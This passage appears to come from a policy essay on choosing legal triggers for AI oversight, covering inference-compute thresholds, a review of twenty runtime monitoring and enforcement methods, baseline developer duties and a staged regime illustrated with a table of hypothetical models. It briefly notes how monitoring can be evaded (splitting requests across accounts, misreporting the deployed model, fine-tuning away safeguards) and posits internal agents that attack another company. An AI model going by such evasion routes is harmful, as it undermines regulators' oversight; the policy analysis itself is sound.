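Inference compute can at least be measured, but it matters a great deal what is counted together. If a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B handles a billion requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 8 × 10^23 operations a day and passes 10^25 in less than two weeks. Most of those requests could be for homework help and recipes. A single hacking run of 50 million tokens would be roughly a twenty-thousandth of one day's total. A threshold on total inference would therefore measure how heavily a model is used, and the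 law would need a threshold for each task or customer to single out the hacker.

Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify and enforce rules on AI models while they are running. For fifteen of them, at least one large provider already uses the underlying technology. This still falls far short of a system that regulators could rely on, because Ansari's ratings assume a cooperative company and users of limited skill. A user can spread requests over many accounts, a company can lie about which model it is running, and anyone who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove the safeguards trained into it. Ansari found none of the twenty adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. A second person re-rated seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five, so individual ratings could be off by a step.

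Checking customers' identities is also harder for inference than for training. A cloud company has few customers who rent thousands of chips for months, but it may handle millions of small, automated requests. Monitoring each request also reveals far more about a person than monitoring a training run does.

### Baseline duties for every developer

According to the Governor of California, the state's November 2026 review recommends independent testing, wider incident reporting, an emergency shutdown power, and baseline safety standards set by the state instead of the companies. All AI companies would have to follow those standards, which would avoid part of the problem of deciding which companies to oversee. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

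Developers could not avoid baseline duties by staying under a threshold, and these duties would reach the small developers that every other trigger misses. But the duties have to be cheap. Suppose an independent evaluation cost $400,000, the value of the computing credits that METR used to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That would add about 6% to the compute bill for a 10^25 run at Heim and Koessler's prices. For a 10^23 run, which costs about $70,000, the evaluation would cost nearly six times as much as the training. A company of five people could manage to keep records, name a contact and report a short list of serious incidents.

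The governor's announcement also describes the independent oversight as for "powerful AI models", so the state would still need a way to decide which models are powerful. Testing during training needs a trigger known before the model is finished, and compute and company size are the only good candidates.

The cap on self-improvement would need yet another measure, since it concerns what a company does with its models. Kaplan's estimate of how much AI speeds up research could serve, but such estimates are disputed, and METR and Tadepalli reached very different figures for Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule that is easier to check. As Faisal describes it, developers would wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

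### Combining the triggers

These measures become available at different times, so a law could use them in sequence. Every developer would keep records and report serious incidents. A developer that planned a run above 10^25 FLOP, or whose total research compute was very large, would have to notify the regulator and have its most capable models tested before staff or customers used them. The first safeguards would be based on the test results. After that, the duties would become heavier or lighter depending on evidence from use, and a model that had not been tested could be brought under oversight.

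| Hypothetical model | Before use | Evidence from use | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Tests find little | Few failures in a year | Lighter duties |
| Distilled model from a small firm, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 50 million users | No test required | Repeated reports of dangerous medical advice | Tests and monitoring, as for a larger model |
| Internal agents, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Tests find strong hacking ability | An attack on another company | A halt, and an outside review before restarting |
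| Open-weight model from a small firm, 9 × 10^24 FLOP | No test required | Criminals use downloaded copies | Warnings and better defences; nobody can recall the copies |

The first three rows work reasonably well because each model stays on somebody's servers, where someone can still intervene. They also need rules about what evidence counts. If a company's duties grew with every failure it found, it would have an incentive not to look, so the law would have to require a minimum amount of searching and treat failures more severely when outsiders found them first.

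Evidence of safety is also easier for large companies to produce. Suppose the regulator lightened a developer's duties once it was 95% confident that fewer than one conversation in a million was seriously harmful. The developer would need about three million checked conversations, none of them seriously harmful. OpenAI could collect that many from ChatGPT in a day, while a start-up with 10,000 conversations a month would need 25 years. Sacks's complaint about rules that favour rich laboratories would then apply to evidence from use as well as to the compute threshold, unless small developers could qualify another way, such as by passing a standard test.

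The main objection to the last row is that the combination uses training compute to decide which models can skip testing before release, and compute has become less reliable for that decision than for any other. Evidence from use is supposed to correct the mistakes. It can do that for bad medical advice, after some harm and delay, but it comes too late for the harms that most justify testing before release, such as an epidemic.

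This problem is likely to grow, because better algorithms and distillation increasingly allow smaller training runs to produce models with dangerous abilities. Lowering the threshold would help for a while. A company-wide trigger would cover large developers whose methods have become very efficient. Legislators could also require a short set of tests on biology and hacking before anyone publishes a capable model's parameters, whatever its training compute, because publication cannot be undone.

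Those additions would close much of the gap for developers who obey the law, but they would not stop a small group that ignores it or operates in a country without such rules. Protection against such groups has to come from defences outside the model, such as DNA screening and software patches.
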